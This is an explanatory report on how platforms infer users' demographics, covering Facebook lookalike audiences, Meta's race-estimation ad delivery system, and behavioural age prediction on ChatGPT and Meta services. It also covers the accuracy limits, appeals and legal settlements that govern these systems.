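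These tools look up or analyse a name, sometimes with an address, rather than a user embedding, and they use no data about what the person buys or reads. One tool in the ranking study, NamePrism, does learn embeddings, but of names. The tools' error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would misclassify Ana from her shopping. A model that uses embeddings might correctly classify a woman with an ambiguous name but misclassify one with unusual tastes, so an auditor would have to measure its errors separately.

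### Lookalike audiences

Advertisers can reach a demographic group without anyone predicting who belongs to it. To build a lookalike audience, an advertiser uploads a list of people, such as existing customers, and the platform finds other users who resemble them. The platform could do this with user embeddings by averaging the vectors of the people on the list and choosing the users whose vectors are closest to that average. If most people on the list are women, the average will lie closer to women's vectors than to men's, and so will the vectors of most of the chosen users.

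After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in 2019 to change its lookalike tool for housing, job and credit advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, postcode, religious and political views, and several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this made the audiences more balanced. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men, used both versions of the tool to build an audience from each list, and showed every audience the same advertisement for Google's search engine.

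When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. The audiences also resembled the lists in age. Lists of voters aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9, while lists of those aged 65 and over produced averages between 57 and 63. Facebook didn't report race, so the researchers estimated it indirectly. The results suggest that the new tool could reproduce racial imbalances too.

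These figures describe who saw the advertisement, which depends on Facebook's delivery system as well as the chosen audience. When an old-style audience was built from a list with equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of the people who saw the advertisement were men. The tools can still be compared, because the same delivery system served both. But a balanced audience doesn't guarantee that a balanced group will see the advertisement. When the researchers aimed two job advertisements at one balanced audience, Facebook showed the one for artificial intelligence jobs mostly to young men and the one for supermarket jobs mostly to middle-aged women.

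The researchers didn't accuse Facebook of building the new tool badly. Removing gender from a podcast recommender at Spotify had also failed to hide most listeners' gender, which could still be predicted from their vectors, and Facebook had far more information about its users than which podcasts they listened to.

### Estimating race to reduce skew

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later began to estimate race to balance who sees certain advertisements. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Under the settlement, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also had to build a new system to reduce disparities in ad delivery.

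Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements in January 2023, and for job and credit advertisements later that year. The system uses BISG to estimate the racial mix of the people who have seen an advertisement so far, then adjusts who sees it next. Imana and colleagues point out that BISG only measures the imbalance. The delivery decisions rely on user embeddings, which contain many behavioural signals that correlate with race.

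The system can therefore reduce the imbalance measured using BISG and still leave some of the real imbalance. Imana and colleagues couldn't tell whether Meta corrects for BISG's errors. Meta used a cut-off of 0.5, the same cut-off that mislabelled so many people in North Carolina, although error rates among Meta's users may differ. If the errors are unrelated to ad delivery, the true imbalance is larger than the measured one, but if they are linked to which users the embeddings favour, the measured imbalance could be too high or too low.

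Marketing Dive reported that an outside firm, Guidehouse, was responsible for checking Meta's compliance. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee the settlement until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, but that alone doesn't mean Meta has stopped using the system.

### Whether to infer, ask or do without

The main argument for predicting people's race or gender is that discrimination is otherwise very hard to prove. An audit that used voter records showed that Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements unevenly by gender and race, and it helped prompt the Justice Department's lawsuit. In places without such records, auditors may have to choose between using imperfect predicted labels and not auditing at all. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferring race gave the wrong size for disparities but could still help detect their direction.

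Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that better data and methods alone won't overcome discrimination. They warn that gathering demographic data exposes people to privacy risks and miscategorisation, and that companies may use the data for purposes people didn't expect. Whole communities can also suffer if companies expand surveillance in the name of fairness, or if outsiders decide what it means to belong to a group and what counts as unfair treatment.

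These objections apply both to asking people for their demographics and to predicting them, but prediction also gives people no chance to refuse. Asking also produces better labels. LinkedIn and Meta have both invited users to state their demographics, though those who accept may differ from those who don't. An auditor could combine the approaches by asking a modest random sample of users, using their answers to estimate how often the predictions are wrong, and correcting the totals for everyone else. This would solve much of the statistical problem, but most people still wouldn't have agreed to take part.

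An audit needs only totals for each group, so the auditor can delete the individual predictions afterwards. A company that uses predictions to correct its decisions has to keep predicting who belongs to which group, and some people will get a worse decision because the prediction was wrong. Inferring demographics is therefore much easier to justify for measuring discrimination than for treating individuals differently, particularly members of small groups.

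The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data, such as data on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. Gender and age aren't specially protected, so ordinary data protection rules govern their use.

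High-risk systems include those that target job advertisements or assess people's creditworthiness, but not a typical shop's product recommendations. In the proposal that led to the 2026 changes to the Act, the European Commission sought to extend the permission to other AI systems, and to companies that use AI systems as well as those that build them. The 2024 text also limits later uses of the sensitive data by barring providers from passing it on to others and requiring them to delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

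## Age prediction from behaviour on consumer platforms

ChatGPT, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook predict users' ages to decide who gets restrictions meant for minors. If a prediction is wrong, an adult may lose features until they prove their age, or a minor may get an account without protections.

Platforms used to rely on the age people stated at sign-up, which a child can easily change. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that about 80% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one social media service in 2024, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*.

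Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* explains the industry's terms for different ways to determine a user's age. Age estimation uses an email address or biometrics, such as a photo of a face, while age inference uses behaviour. OpenAI calls its age inference "age prediction". Age verification usually means checking stronger evidence, such as an identity document.

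### What the companies disclose

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the owner's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics that people talk about. Including topics could make the model more accurate, but it might mistake a teacher who asks about homework every evening for a pupil.

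To estimate age, Meta, which owns Instagram, combines text and interactions with visual clues from photos and videos. The company's examples of these clues, quoted by Biometric Update, are height and bone structure. Meta says this isn't facial recognition, because the system doesn't identify the person in the picture. Biometric Update describes YouTube's system as machine learning models that analyse how people use the service.

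These systems may or may not use embeddings. "Machine learning" could mean anything from a few decision trees to a large neural network, and OpenAI's pages don't name the type of model either. The four signals in OpenAI's announcement would fit in a short table, without a learned vector. Research on embeddings shows that behaviour can reveal age, but it can't be used to estimate how often these particular systems are wrong.

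### From a score to a restricted account

A system of this kind typically computes a probability $p$ that a user is a minor and restricts the account if $p$ is above a threshold. Suppose treating a minor as an adult does harm $c_m$, and treating an adult as a minor does harm $c_a$. Restricting the account does less harm on average when

$$p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_a \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_m}$$

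If failing to restrict a minor is nine times as harmful as restricting an adult, a platform should restrict any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor, even if the owner is probably an adult. This rule assumes that the predicted probabilities are calibrated, and someone still has to decide how harmful each mistake is.

OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, but it has said that it would rather treat an adult as a minor than a minor as an adult. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. If the company isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 version and leaves adults to prove their age. But it also has a commercial reason not to restrict too many adults, because it doesn't show advertisements in accounts it treats as minors'.

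Young adults probably bear much of the burden of this caution. Suppose a model's age estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 years. To miss only 10% of 17-year-olds, the platform must restrict everyone whose estimated age is below 17 + 1.28 × 4 = 22.1 years. With a standard deviation of 2 years, the cut-off falls to 19.6. The table shows how many adults of each age the platform would restrict.

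| True age | Restricted, standard deviation 4 years | Restricted, standard deviation 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 85% | 78% |
| 20 | 70% | 41% |
| 25 | 24% | Under 1% |
| 30 | 2% | Under 1% |

The better model solves the problem for 25-year-olds but hardly helps 18-year-olds, because they are so close in age to the 17-year-olds the platform is trying to identify.

Age estimates that are biased for one group would create a further gap. If the less accurate model's estimates were 3 years too low on average for a particular group, the platform would restrict about half of that group's 25-year-olds instead of 24%. If they were 3 years too high, it would miss 30% of the group's 17-year-olds instead of 10%. Errors about older users matter less here. The language model that failed to identify anyone over 45 from their ChatGPT history would do harm only if it classified them as minors.

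Repeated predictions increase the number of adults affected. According to OpenAI's help page, an updated prediction can move someone out of the adult version after they have used it. If a model wrongly flagged a random 1% of adults every month, it would flag about 11% of them at least once in a year. In practice, the share would probably be lower, since the model would tend to flag the same people again.

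There appear to be no published measurements of which adults these systems misclassify. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults in teen mode, but such complaints can't establish an error rate. The signals these systems use suggest that the adults at risk are those who are active at hours typical of teenagers or discuss subjects typical of them, parents who share a device or an account with a child, and people whose accounts are too new to provide much information. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody seems to have published a test of them.

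### Appeals and who can use them

Suppose ChatGPT flags Ana, who is 25, as possibly under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, the system automatically moves her to a version for teenagers, which limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and some other content. If she had been using the adult version, she also gets an email and a prompt to verify her age.

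To appeal, Ana goes to Persona, a company that checks identities. Depending on her country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

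Some adults will find it harder than others to confirm their age. An adult without a camera can use a document, and in many places an adult without a document can use a selfie. In Italy, however, Persona may ask for both. A selfie check may also estimate age from the face, so a young-looking 19-year-old could fail it and then need a document. OpenAI promised in January that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. On its help page, OpenAI now repeats that promise for adults who lost the adult version after an updated prediction, but in other situations it tells people to check whether verification is available.

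Appeals can lead to unequal outcomes even when a model misclassifies adults in two groups at the same rate. Suppose it wrongly classifies 10% of the adults in each group as minors and restricts their access. If 80% of the restricted adults in the first group appeal successfully but only 40% in the second do, 2% of all adults in the first group and 6% in the second remain restricted. An auditor should therefore measure errors both before appeals, to count the adults who have to prove their age, and after appeals, to count those who never regain access.

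On Meta's services, people can contest a prediction through Yoti, another age-checking company. Wrong predictions will soon matter more there, because Meta has agreed to tighter restrictions on teenagers in a settlement with American attorneys general. According to the digital rights group EFF (2026), teenagers will have two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, not counting long videos, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. except to messages. An adult who works evenings and relaxes online after midnight would run into the overnight limit every day if misclassified as a teenager. Teenagers can loosen the limits by linking their account to a parent's, but this is unlikely to help a misclassified 40-year-old.

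The settlement requires Meta to offer a clear way to appeal, decide appeals in a timely manner and give reasons. The age checks won't require government identification (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes*), so adults without documents should fare better than they might elsewhere. Even adults whom Meta classifies correctly have to go through an age check. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to this in a statement that Fortune (2026) published, calling the checks "invasive".

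### Legal limits on Meta's errors

The settlement, a court-enforceable agreement called a consent judgment, sets numerical limits on one kind of mistake. A federal judge in California signed it on August 26, 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It covers users in 47 states, Washington, D.C., and four territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas didn't join.

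Meta has a year to apply at least one age check to every Instagram and Facebook user in those places. The checks sort people into three groups: under 13, 13 to 17, and 18 or over. The judgment limits the "U18 False Positive Rate", the share of minors whom a check classifies as adults. (The positive class here is "adult", so a limit of 10% means that recall for minors must be at least 90%.)

| Type of check | Deadline | Ages 16–17 | Ages 13–15 |
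|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| Meta's own | August 2027 | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own | August 2028 | 10% | 5% |

EFF's summary gives limits of 10% and 3% for both types of check, but the clause it quotes allows 5% for younger teenagers when Meta uses its own method. The strictest pair of limits, 10% and 3%, therefore applies only to commercially available checks.

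The clause sets different limits for methods depending on who developed them, regardless of whether they analyse faces or behaviour. The one exception is that a Meta method must meet the commercial limits if it uses essentially the same technology as a commercial product. A model based on people's activity on Instagram would probably fall under the looser limits, unless a vendor sells something that works the same way.

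All of these limits exclude "method circumvention", so a 15-year-old who gets past a face scan by having an older brother sit in front of the camera presumably doesn't count as an error. The true share of minors with adult accounts could therefore be higher than the official rate. To deal with this, Meta must limit repeated attempts and monitor accounts for behaviour that suggests a supposed adult is a teenager. When it removes someone under 13, it will also check the ages of their friends, according to Fortune (2026). That makes sense because children's friends are often about the same age, but an error about one child can lead to checks on others.

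The judgment sets no limit on how many adults Meta may classify as minors, so a system that treated every user as a teenager would meet every accuracy requirement in the table. Meta has commercial reasons not to do that, and wrongly restricted adults can appeal. New users who haven't gone through a check after 14 days also get a teenager's restrictions, whatever age they state.

The limits apply to whole age bands, so a method can meet them and still miss more people in some groups within a band. For example, if it misses 28% of 16- and 17-year-olds in a minority that makes up a tenth of the band, and 8% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10%, exactly the limit.

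### Error rates and independent tests

The only error rate to emerge for any of these systems comes from a leak. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder and Sherwood News repeated the figure from that report, so they don't confirm it independently. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million.

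That figure describes the system in early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved it since. On its own, it is also weak evidence of how good the system was, because a model that restricted a random 88% of all accounts would also miss 12% of minors. An outsider would also need to know how many adults the model restricts, which OpenAI hasn't published. Meta's judgment doesn't apply to ChatGPT, but a 12% miss rate in both teenage bands would meet Meta's first-year limit for its own methods at ages 16 and 17 and exceed it at 13 to 15.

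Meta launched its latest AI age checks without accuracy data, as eWeek reported in its headline. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta’s new rules for kids* reports that Meta's earlier attempts to catch false ages "did not always work" and that the settlement provides for regular outside audits. Those audits could produce the first reliable accuracy figures, though their value to anyone else depends on whether Meta has to publish them.

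No company appears to have published error rates for behavioural age prediction by gender, ethnicity, disability, language or country. The American standards agency NIST, by contrast, tests programs that estimate age from photographs of faces and publishes the results by demographic group. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the programs' ranking changes with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold. A company choosing one of these programs can therefore look for one that works well for its own users. NIST's results can't be carried over to behavioural systems, because a group whose age is hard to estimate from faces may not be hard to estimate from online behaviour.

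Behavioural systems are also harder to test from outside. A laboratory can run every face program on the same photographs, but each platform has its own private logs and signals. Researchers could still test ChatGPT without OpenAI's help, because users can see in their settings whether it treats them as under 18 or as adults. Volunteers could report that category along with their true age, gender, ethnicity and first language. The researchers would have to leave out anyone who had already verified their age. To estimate an error rate of about 3% to within 1 percentage point, they would need roughly 1,100 volunteers from each group they compare.
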